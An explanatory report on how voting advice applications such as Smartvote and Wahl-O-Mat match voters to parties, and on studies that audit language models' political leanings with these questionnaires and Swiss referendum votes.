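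The study also scores each rule for party bias by measuring how far the eight largest parties' shares under that rule differ from the median under the other six. The average difference is 23.0% for Euclidean distance, 14.3% for city-block distance and 3.6% for identical answers. But the median depends on which rules the researchers included, and a test with more variants of Euclidean distance would make Euclidean distance look less biased. The score therefore shows how unusual a rule is among the seven, not its tilt against an independent baseline. An auditor who judges a chatbot by a single rule has the same problem, because a chatbot that favours strong answers could look tilted under Euclidean distance and accurate under a directional rule.

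### Placing voters on a two-dimensional map

Kieskompas and its relatives in other countries use the answers to place voters and parties on a map. One axis usually runs from left to right and the other from progressive to conservative. In a simple version, the tool assigns each statement to an axis and averages the answers, reversing the sign where agreement points the other way:

position on an axis = Σ (answers to its statements) ÷ (number of its statements)

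distance on the map = √((difference on axis 1)² + (difference on axis 2)²)

Averaging can hide disagreement. Suppose the left-right axis consists of two statements, one to raise the minimum wage and one to nationalise the railways. A voter fully agrees with the first and fully disagrees with the second, and a party answers the other way round. Both end up in the middle of the axis, so the distance between them is zero, although they disagree on both statements.

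Averaging is reasonable if the statements on an axis all measure the same underlying attitude. One odd answer then has little effect, and the average may represent the voter better than any single response. Researchers can test whether the statements do this. Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, compared the maps of national electoral compasses in established democracies and in semi-authoritarian and transitional systems. The compasses all used the same two-dimensional model, which failed to capture significant differences between the countries' party systems. Louwerse and Otjes (2012), in *Design challenges in cross-national VAAs*, found a related problem in the EU Profiler, the first VAA to cover many countries at once. Its party positions agreed moderately to highly with other measures, but most of its issue dimensions had low reliability, meaning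 that their statements did not fit together well.

Maps may also represent politicians' views better than voters' views. In the Smartvote data, the three main dimensions captured over half of the variation in candidates' answers but only around 30% in voters' answers. Voters mix positions more freely than parties do, as StemWijzer's editors argued, so a map that separates the parties clearly can misplace many users.

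Rosema and Louwerse tried to build a map for the Dutch city of Nijmegen from the 25 statements of a local VAA, but only seven fitted well enough to use. When they varied the number of answer options and kept those seven statements on the same axes, 66% to 76% of users kept the same top match. When they built a separate map for each answer scale, only 26% to 39% did. A purpose-built national map should be more stable, because these statements had not been chosen with a map in mind and local politics may have less structure than national politics. Still, the experiment shows that a user's top match can depend heavily on how the map is built, which users never see.

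### Answer scales of different lengths

The Nijmegen data came from De Stem Van, a VAA for the 2014 Dutch local elections. Users moved a slider between two labelled ends, and the software recorded a number from 0 to 100. Rosema and Louwerse used these numbers to test the effect of shorter scales. They merged neighbouring slider positions into between 2 and 11 categories, both for 7,318 users in three cities and for the parties, and recalculated the Euclidean distances. The table compares the results with those from the original 101-point scale.

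| Answer options | Users with the same first party | Correlation of party scores |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89% | 0.99 |
| 7 | 86% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.61 |

The party scores hardly change between 101 and 5 options, but about a quarter of users get a different first party. Many voters have two or three parties close together at the top, and a small change in the scores can reorder them. The real drop at the bottom of the table may be larger, because Rosema and Louwerse counted a tie as the same advice if any of the top parties overlapped, and short scales produce more ties. Voters with more extreme answers saw less change, presumably because an answer at the end of the slider stays at the end of any scale.

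The experiment covers only the loss of detail, which Rosema and Louwerse call the mechanical effect. People also respond differently to different scales, for example by choosing the middle option more or less often, and a recalculation cannot capture that. Rosema and Louwerse therefore regard their estimates as a minimum. They also found that the mechanical effect was considerably smaller than the effect of changing the calculation method or the spatial model.

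The slider did not necessarily give the correct advice. Survey research that Rosema and Louwerse review suggests that scales with five or seven points are more reliable than yes-or-no questions, but that reliability falls again beyond about ten points. Few people can distinguish a score of 63 from a score of 67 on motorway speed limits. StemWijzer's makers defend its three options because they find them the clearest for users and similar to democratic decisions, in which people vote for or against a proposal.

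StemWijzer's matching rule, which counts identical answers, also needs a short scale. When Rosema and Louwerse applied it to a 101-point slider, the advice seemed almost arbitrary, because a voter at 80 and a party at 81 count as disagreeing. A builder therefore has to choose the scale and the rule together. With only two answer options, the choice of rule doesn't change the advice when all statements count equally, but half of the users get a different first party than they would with the slider.

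### Skipped questions and missing positions

Smartvote leaves unanswered questions out of the calculation by giving them a weight of zero. Treating them as neutral answers instead would help neutral parties under a rule that counts identical answers. If a voter skipped ten of 30 statements and a party was neutral on those ten, the party would gain ten points. A directional rule would give it no points for them, because it multiplies the voter's answer by the party's and a neutral answer counts as zero.

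Separating "neutral" from "no opinion" in the questionnaire only partly solves this. In the survey research that Rosema and Louwerse cite, some people choose the middle option because their view is neutral and others because they have no view. More people choose it when it is labelled "neutral" than when it is labelled "no opinion".

A missing party position is harder to handle, because it affects the ranking directly. The party gains if the tool adds up distances and leaves the statement out, since a missing answer adds no distance, but loses if the tool counts points, since a missing answer earns no points. Averaging over the statements the party did answer avoids both effects, but then each party's score is based on a different set of statements. Smartvote avoids the problem by requiring candidates to answer every question.

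Users skip later questions more often than earlier ones. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* found that about 96% of Smartvote users answered the first questions, and that this share fell by 0.12 percentage points per question, to about 87% by the last of the 75. Issues near the end therefore affect slightly fewer people's advice. In a simulation, reordering the questions to suit a party increased its share of recommendations by at most 6%. Ties between candidates are also more common when users answer only a few questions. Smartvote broke these ties alphabetically by last name, which could more than triple how often a candidate appeared.

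### What makes one rule better than another

One way to choose between rules is to see which best predicts how users vote. Mendez (2012), in *Matching voters with political parties and candidates*, compared four matching algorithms on data from four VAA experiments. Rosema and Louwerse report that the directional model predicted users' real voting preferences slightly better than Euclidean distance did.

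This test has the advantage of using information from outside the tool. A rule that regularly matched committed socialists with conservatives would probably be flawed, and formulas alone would not reveal that. But Rosema and Louwerse object that a VAA should give a well-reasoned assessment of which party fits a voter's political views, not predict existing preferences. They consider the debate over the two models still open.

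Their objection matters most for people who vote out of habit. A voter may have always supported the same large party but now disagree with most of its policies. A good VAA should place another party first, but the prediction test would count that as a mistake. A rule that happened to favour large, established parties would score well on the test because it would correctly predict how many of these people vote. The test works as intended only for people who already vote on policy and know where the parties stand, and they need advice least.

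The Swiss results suggest that the test also does little to separate the main rules. The party of the top-ranked list was the user's preferred party for 41.8% of voters under city-block distance, 41.0% under Euclidean distance, 40.2% under the angular rule and 35.7% under the identical-answers rule. Euclidean distance and the angular rule differ by less than one percentage point on this test, but The Centre's share of the top places differs by six points between them. An auditor could use the test to reject a very poor rule, such as one that scored 29.0%, but not to choose between these two, even though the choice matters a great deal to The Centre.

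The matching rule that best predicts votes may also vary between countries. In *Modelling Proximity Versus Directional Logic in VAAs*, Mendez asks whether voters reason differently where parties compete for the centre than where they move away from it. If they do, choosing the rule that best predicts votes could give different advice to two people with the same answers, facing parties with the same positions, because other voters in their countries vote differently.

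*Recommender Systems for Democracy* includes a measure that does not rely on votes, namely how often voters disagreed with their recommended candidates on the questions they had marked as especially important. The rate was lowest under the angular rule, at 7.0%, followed by Euclidean distance at 7.8%, city-block distance at 11.0% and identical answers at 15.0%. The formulas for the two best rules square the weights, so questions marked as important count for more. Part of their advantage probably comes from this squaring and would disappear if city-block distance used larger weights.

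*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* argues that a VAA should respect how its users compare and combine issues, and that current tools don't because their developers fix the distances and weights in advance. *Learning VAA* similarly criticizes applying one model of voting to every issue. Matching by distance makes sense when a voter wants a specific tax rate, but the same voter may simply be for or against a road, in which case matching by direction makes more sense.

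The first of these papers suggests using survey data or a learning algorithm to fill the gap. An algorithm that learns from intended votes would again reflect voting habits. Asking users directly how they weigh large and small disagreements avoids that problem but makes the questionnaire longer and the result harder to check by hand.

Outsiders can test this only if they know the matching rule. The Lausanne Declaration, a set of standards that VAA makers and researchers drew up, calls for matching algorithms to be public and explained to users. Isotalo (2020) found in *Designing Voting Advice Applications* that most Finnish developers did not disclose theirs.

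Rosema and Louwerse recommend that VAAs show a small set of parties instead of a single best match, since no tool can really determine which party is closest. The order of the parties would still matter if, as in the British experiment, only the party listed first gains support.

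## How Wahl-O-Mat and similar tools write statements, place parties and choose which to show

Every test of a matching rule starts from stored answers, so it can't show whether a statement misled voters, whether a party answered honestly, or whether the site displayed that party at all. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is a good case for examining these questions, because its makers have described their process in some detail and courts have twice stopped the tool over which parties it showed.

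### From 80 drafts to 38 statements

People aged 16 to 26 help write and select Wahl-O-Mat's statements in a workshop. *Der Wahl-O-Mat im „Superwahljahr“* (Marschall and Schrenk, 2021) is an insider account of the process, since Marschall's university team helps develop the tool and Schrenk works for bpb. Before the 2022 state election in North Rhine-Westphalia, the young editors, agency staff and experts from research, journalism and education drew up 83 statements from party programmes and campaign announcements, according to a local news report (Ddorf-Aktuell, *Düsseldorf*, 2022).

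Every party in the election then receives the same form letter with about 80 statements, according to a bpb letter about its correspondence with the parties. After the parties answer, the makers choose 38 of the statements for the tool. A few parties ask questions about the process or the statements, often by telephone. If one party gets a clarification that the others don't, two parties could answer the same statement with different policies in mind.

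bpb involves young editors because it created the tool partly to get young people to vote. In recent years, however, only 20% to 30% of users have been under 30. Young editors might overlook an issue such as care for the elderly, to the disadvantage of parties that campaign on it. An auditor could ask an older group to choose 38 statements from the same 80 and compare the advice shares, much as Walgrave and colleagues did with random selections.

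### Statements that break the rules of survey design

In *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave coded 954 statements from 26 VAAs, including three editions of Wahl-O-Mat. Nine organisations had made the VAAs for national elections in nine countries between 2002 and 2012.

The researchers first compared the statements with the builders' published aims. The tools covered a wide range of issues, and 86% of the statements dealt with future policy, as the builders intended. But the issues with the most statements weren't the ones party manifestos covered most. In the 19 VAAs with comparable data, the economy made up 23% of the manifesto text but only 4% of the statements. Some of this gap may come from how the coders sorted issues. A tax cut for businesses, for example, could count as economic policy or as government finance,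 which made up 5% of the text and 14% of the statements. Even so, a party that campaigns mainly on the economy may find few statements that set it apart.

VAAs also had more left-right statements in countries where parties held more extreme left-right positions. The correlation was strong (0.87) but based on only six countries. If Lefevere and Walgrave are right that such statements favour more extreme parties, that advantage would be largest where politics is already most polarised.

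Van Camp and colleagues then applied four rules from survey research. A statement should propose something concrete and cover only one thing. It should not propose "more" or "less" of something, which they call quantification, or add an example that brings in a second issue, which they call qualification. The last two rules draw on Gemenis, who had examined VAAs as a source of data on party positions. The table also includes one of the builders' own criteria, that a statement should divide the parties.

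| Problem | Wahl-O-Mat 2002–2009 | All 26 VAAs | Lowest and highest by builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks more than one thing | 10% | 17% | 7% (Vote Compass), 32% (Wahlkabine) |
| Asks for more or less of something | 15% | 19% | 10% (Vote Match), 27% (StemWijzer) |
| Adds a distracting example | 2% | 3% | 0% (five builders), 10% (Wahlkabine) |
| Does not divide the main parties | 9% | 7% | 0% (StemWijzer), 22% (YLE) |

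A statement can have several of these problems, so the rows do not add up to a total failure rate. The coding was also strict, since it counted a statement as asking more than one thing even if the extra clause only gave background, and it ignored neutral answers and very small parties when checking whether a statement divided the parties. Wahl-O-Mat's statements had the lowest average concreteness of the nine builders, at 2.31 on a scale from 1 (vague) to 3 (very concrete), compared with 2.51 overall.

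Van Camp and colleagues did not test whether these faults helped any party, but their examples suggest how a party could benefit. In 2011, Smartvote asked whether Switzerland should legalise consuming both hard and soft drugs and possessing them for personal use. A party that wanted to legalise only cannabis could answer no, and would then match voters who opposed any legalisation. The party could also use the wording to hide an unpopular position.

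The direction of a proposal determines whether a party that defends the status quo matches voters who want more of something or voters who want less. For example, StemWijzer's 2002 edition proposed heavier punishment for repeat offenders. A party content with existing sentences would disagree, and so would a voter who wanted shorter ones, so the tool would count them as a match. If the statement had proposed lighter punishment, the same party would instead have matched voters who wanted longer sentences. A builder could reduce the overall effect by varying the direction across statements, but it would remain within each one.

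More precise wording should help, because parties find it harder to misrepresent their position on a concrete proposal. But Van Camp and colleagues warn that adding dates, amounts and conditions can turn one question into several. Their own figures support this only weakly. Wahlkabine's statements were very concrete and the most likely to combine several questions. But Vote Match, which had the most concrete statements, had an average share of multiple questions and the lowest share of proposals for more or less of something.

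### Changing the heading above a statement

A statement can follow all these rules and still present an issue from one side. In *Voting wiser*, Van de Pol (2016) tested this by showing users of a VAA in Utrecht the same statements under different headings, each suggesting in a word or two what the issue was about. For example, a hypothetical proposal for cameras in the city centre might appear under "privacy" or "safety". Right-wing headings led to slightly more right-wing answers, and left-wing headings to slightly more left-wing ones. The effect was statistically significant and appeared among people with both high and low interest in politics.

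In a very large group, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Its effect on the advice depends on whether the frames favour the same side. Suppose each heading changes the answer of 2% of users. Over 30 statements, that is an average of 0.6 changed answers per user. If all the headings favour the right, these changes add up, but if half favour the left, they largely cancel out across users. An auditor should therefore look for a consistent direction as well as for individual loaded words.

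Van de Pol argues that framing in the statements themselves must have larger effects, since even changing the heading shifted people's opinions. This is plausible, but the experiment kept the statements the same, so it couldn't measure that effect.

Random assignment can also test whether positive or negative wording changes users' answers. Half the users might see a proposal to allow cars in a city centre, and half a proposal to ban them. The auditor reverses the second group's answers and compares them with the first group's. If 55% support cars under the first wording and 50% under the second, the first wording gives each pro-car party a match with five more users in every hundred. Party officials answering from an agreed programme are probably less sensitive to wording, so their answers would not shift enough to offset the shift in voters' answers.

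Because of the framing result, van de Pol suggested that VAAs give users background information and arguments for and against each statement, perhaps without party labels. Wahl-O-Mat, by contrast, shows no explanations while people answer, so as not to influence them, according to Marschall and Schrenk. Both sides have a point, because a short statement already frames the issue and a longer text offers more opportunities to do so. The Utrecht method could help settle the matter by testing whether the headings still affect answers when users also see balanced arguments.

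### Who decides where a party stands

In Wahl-O-Mat, the parties place themselves by answering agree, disagree or neutral to each statement. They can add a written explanation, which users have been able to read in the tool since 2009. For the 2025 federal election, the makers questioned the parties and checked their announcements extensively, according to heise online's *Less than two weeks until the election*.

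Self-placement lets a party speak for itself, but it also gives the party a reason to hedge. Let a be the share of users who agree with a statement, d the share who disagree and n the share who are neutral. Under the scoring rule that bpb published, a party's average points per user are:

- for answering agree: 2a + n
- for answering neutral: a + d + 2n
- for answering disagree: 2d + n

Since the three shares add up to one, switching from agree to neutral changes the average by 1 − 2a. So a party that supports a proposal gets a higher average score by answering neutral if fewer than half of users agree with the proposal. The next table shows the points if 30% of users agree, 60% disagree and 10% are neutral.

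| Party's answer | Average points, Wahl-O-Mat | Average points, StemWijzer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Neutral | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Disagree | 1.3 | 0.6 |

If the party hedged in this way on ten of the 38 statements, it would gain four points out of 76, or about five percentage points of agreement. Under StemWijzer's rule, this would lower its score. Changing the answer to disagree would give it the highest score under both rules, but fact-checkers could use the manifesto to disprove that answer more easily than a neutral one.

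A higher average doesn't necessarily put a party first for more users. The 30% who support the proposal would agree with the party less than before, and they probably include its most likely voters. Hedging may therefore move a party up many users' lists but out of first place on its core supporters' lists. An auditor can check this for a given election by changing each party's least popular answers to neutral and recalculating the advice shares. The Smartvote simulation with milder answers used the same approach.

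Manifesto coding leaves the party less room for this. Kieskompas derived party positions from election programmes, according to guidelines collected by Van Camp and colleagues. Coders can cite the passage behind each position, and the party can't adjust its answer after seeing the statement. But manifestos often don't mention the exact proposal. The coder must then enter neutral, leave the position blank or infer it from the rest of the programme, and each choice can help or hurt the party, depending on the matching rule. Small and new parties with short manifestos would leave more proposals unmentioned, so coding every manifesto the same way could still produce more errors for them.

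Existing manifesto datasets may not fill these gaps. Van Camp and colleagues used data from the Comparative Manifesto Project to measure how much attention parties gave to each issue. But a coder can't tell from the length of a party's chapter on immigration alone whether the party would agree with a particular statement about asylum.

Experts can also draw on speeches, votes and interviews, so they can often place a party whose manifesto doesn't address an issue. But they may rely on the party's reputation. An expert who expects every left-wing party to oppose a new motorway will miss the one that supports it, a difference that voters might want to know about. Broad expert surveys are of limited help for placing parties, because a VAA needs each party's answer to each specific proposal. Van Camp and colleagues used one such survey, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, for parties' general left-right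 positions.

When several people code the same material, researchers can measure how far they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Van Camp and colleagues had two people code a small share of the statements for features such as concreteness, and the average alpha was 0.8, where 1 means full agreement. Placing a party on a statement often takes more interpretation than coding those features. Suppose two coders place a party on 30 statements and disagree on six, when chance would produce disagreement on 18. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Under StemWijzer's rule, a voter's agreement with that party could differ by up to 20 percentage points depending on whose codes the tool used. Most voters would see a smaller difference because some of the coders' disagreements would cancel out, but a few points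 are often enough to change which party ranks first.

Coders can also agree and be wrong, especially if they share the same assumptions about a party. When researchers compare whole methods, as Louwerse and Otjes did for the EU Profiler, good average agreement can hide large errors for a single party. An auditor should check each party separately and look at the direction of the differences. If a party's own answers are regularly more popular than its manifesto positions, strategic answering is a likely explanation. The expert may be the source of the error if their placements are regularly closer to the party's reputation than the manifesto is.

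### The party Volt and the limit of eight

A party that users never see gets no recommendations, even if the statements are well written and its positions on them are accurate. In September 2008, a Bavarian court stopped the Wahl-O-Mat for that year's state election because it left out the party ödp. The Bavarian youth organisation that published this edition under licence had invited six parties, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Bayern 2008 durch Einstweilige Verfügung gestoppt* (2008).

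The next dispute concerned parties that had answers in the tool but that users had to select before seeing how well they matched. bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019) announced the edition for that year's European election on 3 May. The Federal Returning Officer's *2019 European Election* (2019) lists 41 parties and other political associations that could stand in Germany. Wahl-O-Mat compared users with at most eight at a time, so seeing all 41 would have taken six rounds. Volt Deutschland, a small party, argued before the administrative court in Cologne that this limit violated its right to equal opportunity.

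The court agreed on 20 May, six days before the election. According to *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung* (Bäcker, 2020), a review of German rulings on party law, the court found that the limit put smaller and less familiar parties at a practical disadvantage. This interfered, at least indirectly, with parties' constitutional right to equal opportunity, and the court saw no sufficient justification for it. In 2011, the same court had allowed a limit of eight for a state election.

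The order of the steps was decisive because users had to choose their eight parties before they knew how well any of them matched. They could go back and choose eight others, but the court held that this did not remove the disadvantage. It also rejected the argument that the limit stopped the tool from recommending a party. If Wahl-O-Mat was supposed to help people engage with the parties' programmes, restricting the comparison made it worse at doing so.

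The court did not need to estimate how many recommendations Volt had lost, but a hypothetical example shows how large such a loss could be. Suppose a party would come first for 10% of users in a complete ranking, but only one in five of those users includes it among the eight parties they select to compare. It then comes first for only 2% of all users. The other 8% see a different party at the top and never learn that a closer match exists. An audit that checked only the displayed percentages would miss this, because they are all correct.

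bpb had told the court that it couldn't technically make the change before the election. The judges found this claim unsubstantiated and added that, if necessary, the tool would have to go offline for a time. bpb switched it off and said it would decide whether to appeal or revise the software, as DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reported.

The two sides then settled in court, and bpb committed to changing the tool. bpb confirmed this on 21 June in its *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom-of-information request that had asked for an expert opinion on why the change was technically impossible. bpb explained that it had meant "technical" in a conceptual and educational sense, because the steps leading to the result were part of a teaching method it had developed over years. This is a more serious argument than a shortage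 of programming time, since choosing parties makes users think about whom they would consider, and a list of 41 scores may look more like a recommendation. But the method also favoured parties that were already well known, which was Volt's complaint.

The 2021 version that Marschall and Schrenk describe includes a function called "Tuning". After seeing a result, users can change the selection of parties, their answers or the weights, and see how the ranking changes. In a survey of users before the Baden-Württemberg state election that year, more than 40% said they had used the function or intended to. Another screen compares up to three parties side by side, according to a bpb guide. This limit matters less than the old one because users reach the comparison after seeing a result.

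Wahl-O-Mat treats parties equally within the tool, but not in the publicity around it. When it went online for the 2025 federal election, leading politicians from the eight parties elected to the previous parliament tried it at a press conference, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025). Smaller parties had no such role.

An auditor can measure the effect of leaving parties out by calculating the advice shares twice, once with every party on the ballot and once with only the parties each user saw. The difference for each party is the tilt that the display creates. The auditor needs either records of both users' answers and the parties they selected, or invented voter profiles with a realistic choice of parties. The same comparison works for a chatbot that names only a few parties, if the auditor has the positions of the parties it leaves out.

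## Sixty-six language models answer the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire

The most common test of a chatbot's politics is to have the model fill in a voting advice application as if it were a voter and see which party ranks first. The result depends on the model, the choices of the application's makers, and the choices of the auditor, such as the prompt's instructions and language.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, June 2026) gave the Smartvote questionnaire to 66 models and found that they generally agreed less with parties further to the right. When eight leading models then voted on real Swiss referendums, most of them agreed more with a centrist party than with any other party.

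### Early tests with Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, tested ChatGPT within weeks of its launch by OpenAI in November 2022. They used statements from two VAAs, 38 from Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 German federal election and 30 from StemWijzer for the Dutch election of the same year. On Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT's answers gave a 72.4% match with the Greens, 67.1% with the Left and 38.2% with the far-right AfD. The researchers then repeated the test five times, four of them with a change such as negating the statements or using another language. The Greens came first every time, although the Left tied with them in three of the repeats.

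They also estimated how ChatGPT would have voted by dividing each party's score by the sum of all six scores. This gave the Left 19%, 13.7 percentage points more than its share of the actual vote for those parties. Most of that gap comes from the formula, which pulls every party's estimated share towards one sixth. A respondent that matched all six parties equally would give the Left 16.7%, and would still seem to favour it by about 11 points.

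Later studies used more models and more statements. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) collected 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from eleven elections and told commercial models to answer each with agree, disagree or neutral. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) used the 38 statements for the German election of February 2025. According to Barmettler, it found more than 75% alignment with left-wing parties. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) drew on VAAs from several European countries. The models it tested leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. An audit that reports only the closest party would miss this difference.

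### 67 questions and 184 members of parliament

Barmettler queried 72 models between January 2025 and March 2026 and kept 66, from 27 model families. Smartvote's 2023 questionnaire has 75 questions, but eight ask users to allocate a budget, so Barmettler used the other 67. This removed some of the fiscal questions on which left and right differ most. Each prompt gave the question in German with Smartvote's background information and arguments for and against. The model had to reply with only "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no".

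The reference group was 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, who had answered the same questionnaire. If a is the model's answer on Smartvote's scale from 0 to 100 and p is the party's, then

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (a − p)² ÷ 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" (75) and a party answers "no" (0), the agreement on that question is about 44%, compared with 25% without the squaring. Squared distances helped centre parties when researchers recalculated Smartvote's advice, so the formula could have affected the result. Barmettler repeated the calculation with absolute differences, and the left-to-right pattern kept its direction for all 66 models.

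Barmettler expressed that pattern as one number per model by ranking the six main parties from left to right, ranking them again by agreement with the model, and correlating the two rankings. A value of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average was −0.77 for the eight models that also completed the referendum test. For 37 of the 66 models, agreement did not fall with every step, most often because it was highest with the GLP, the green liberals.

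Barmettler also placed the models on a two-dimensional map built from the politicians' answers. The models clustered left of the average member of parliament, and the parties nearest to the middle of the cluster were the GLP and The Centre. But the agreement scores were generally highest for the SP and the Greens. Both measures use the same model answers, but the map captures only about two thirds of the variation in the politicians' answers, so it can rank parties differently from a score based on all 67 questions.

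Agreement among the leading models of 19 families averaged 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among politicians within a party. Barmettler found no detectable difference by country of origin or between open and closed models. Because their answers are so similar, the 66 models provide far fewer than 66 independent pieces of evidence.

### The same models vote on 48 referendums

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year and receive an official booklet about them. Barmettler gave the booklets for 48 votes, held between March 2021 and March 2026, to nine models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.20, Mistral Large 2512, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Command A. Every model received each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, at three levels of detail: a summary, the summary with factual background, and the full booklet with arguments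 from both sides.

The models had to answer yes or no, and Barmettler compared their answers with the six parties' official voting recommendations. The main results use the short German version of the prompts. Gemini refused 98% of those prompts, which left eight models.

Agreement was 37 percentage points lower than on Smartvote for the SP, 33 points lower for the Greens and only 6 points lower for the liberal FDP. Five of the eight models now agreed most with The Centre, and the average correlation rose from −0.77 to +0.34. The correlation is positive even though agreement peaks in the centre, because the right half of the ranking did better than the left. For example, a model that agreed most with The Centre, followed by the FDP, GLP, SVP, SP and Greens, would have a correlation of 0.54.

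The correlation rose for all eight models. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would move in the same direction with a probability of

2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

Barmettler reports this p-value, which is the lowest the test can give with eight models. The result is unlikely to be due to chance in which models Barmettler chose, but it doesn't explain why the pattern changed.

A model's left-right position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referendums (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). However, with so few models, a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The models' Smartvote positions also varied too little to predict much from.

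### Why the closest party changed

Part of the answer is that some models mostly vote no. Barmettler found that Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals for which a yes vote was progressive and 94% of those for which it was conservative, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. A model that always votes no agrees most with the party that opposes the most proposals, whatever they are about. Since left-wing parties recommended change more often, voting no moved models away from them.

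The other six models said yes about half the time, and their correlations rose too. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles in a questionnaire but become more cautious when a specific bill comes with costs and trade-offs. If so, the same shift should appear in other countries. But Smartvote also asks about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, while the short referendum prompts had none.

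Parliamentary votes offer another test of this idea. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones, so concrete proposals do not always move models to the centre. The models were older and smaller than Barmettler's, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, which may explain the difference. A tendency to vote yes could also contribute, because opposition parties often support motions that governing parties reject.

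Chen and colleagues then attributed the same motion to different parties. Support fell most consistently when the prompt named a right-wing party, especially with GPT-4o mini. This is stronger evidence of a partisan effect than agreement scores are, since only the party's name changed.

Barmettler's two tests differed in several ways. They covered different issues, and the choice of issues alone can change which party comes out closest, as the Belgian simulation showed. Smartvote allowed four answers, while the referendums allowed two. The party positions came from individual politicians for Smartvote and from official recommendations for the referendums. Barmettler argues that a two-point scale lowers agreement without reversing the ranking of parties, which is plausible but does not address the other differences. A cleaner experiment would present the same proposals once as questionnaire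 items and once as referendum texts.

The models may also have seen the results of the votes in their training data. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 47 of 48 votes. Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in how often the models matched the outcome. Command A's rate fell from 80% to 75% and Llama's from 75% to 62.5%, but each had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the later figure by 12.5 points. Memorised outcomes could explain the shift between parties, though Barmettler says they could not, if the winning side followed The Centre's recommendation more often than the SP's. A model that repeated the outcomes would then look closer to The Centre.

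### One proposal in four languages

For some models, the language of the booklet mattered more than its content. The table gives the results for the short version, in percent.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 94 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 83 |
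| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 81 |
| Command A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 50 |

Only Llama and Mistral had statistically significant language effects. Llama answered yes to nearly every proposal in Italian but to only about half in French. Mistral mostly answered no in German and yes in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh prompts. If those refusals counted as no, its yes rate in Romansh would be about 48%, still far above the German figure.

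Barmettler found no sign that models pick up the views of each language community from their training text. The differences between the German and French answers did not follow the differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, though with 48 votes the test would often miss a moderate relationship. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, using a political questionnaire in 14 languages. They attribute the variation to drift in the measurement rather than to a separate political outlook for each language.

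Changing the language can also have a small effect. *Large Means Left* (2025) put Wahl-O-Mat statements to models in German and English, and Barmettler cites the resulting shift as 3.5 points. That would still be enough to swap two parties that are close together. The Smartvote test was only in German, so its results may not hold for a user who writes in French or Italian.

### Models that refuse to answer

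Gemini's refusal rate also depended on the prompt. It refused 98% of the short German versions, 54% of the short Romansh ones and 13% when it received the full text. Grok, by contrast, refused more often with longer texts. On Smartvote, Barmettler excluded four models, including two versions of Gemini, because they refused more than a quarter of the questions. The averages therefore describe only the models that usually answer. Barmettler replaced the remaining missing answers with the neutral midpoint of the scale and found that using other values did not remove the models' distance from the average politician.

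An audit that leaves out refusals can miss a political difference in which users get an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) tested this in 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six AI systems. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost no other users.

### Forced choices and free answers

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue that a choice a model makes only when forced is poor evidence of a political view. In January 2024 they tested ten models on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, four models never picked an answer from the list. The researchers examined 100 replies without a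 valid choice. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

They then replaced the list with writing tasks, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 (version 1106) went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B (version 0.1) did so on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any proposition. This suggests that the multiple-choice format made these models more inclined to agree, much as Grok and Mistral Large were inclined to vote no on the referendums. The writing tasks still constrained the models somewhat, because the prompts told them to take a clear stance.

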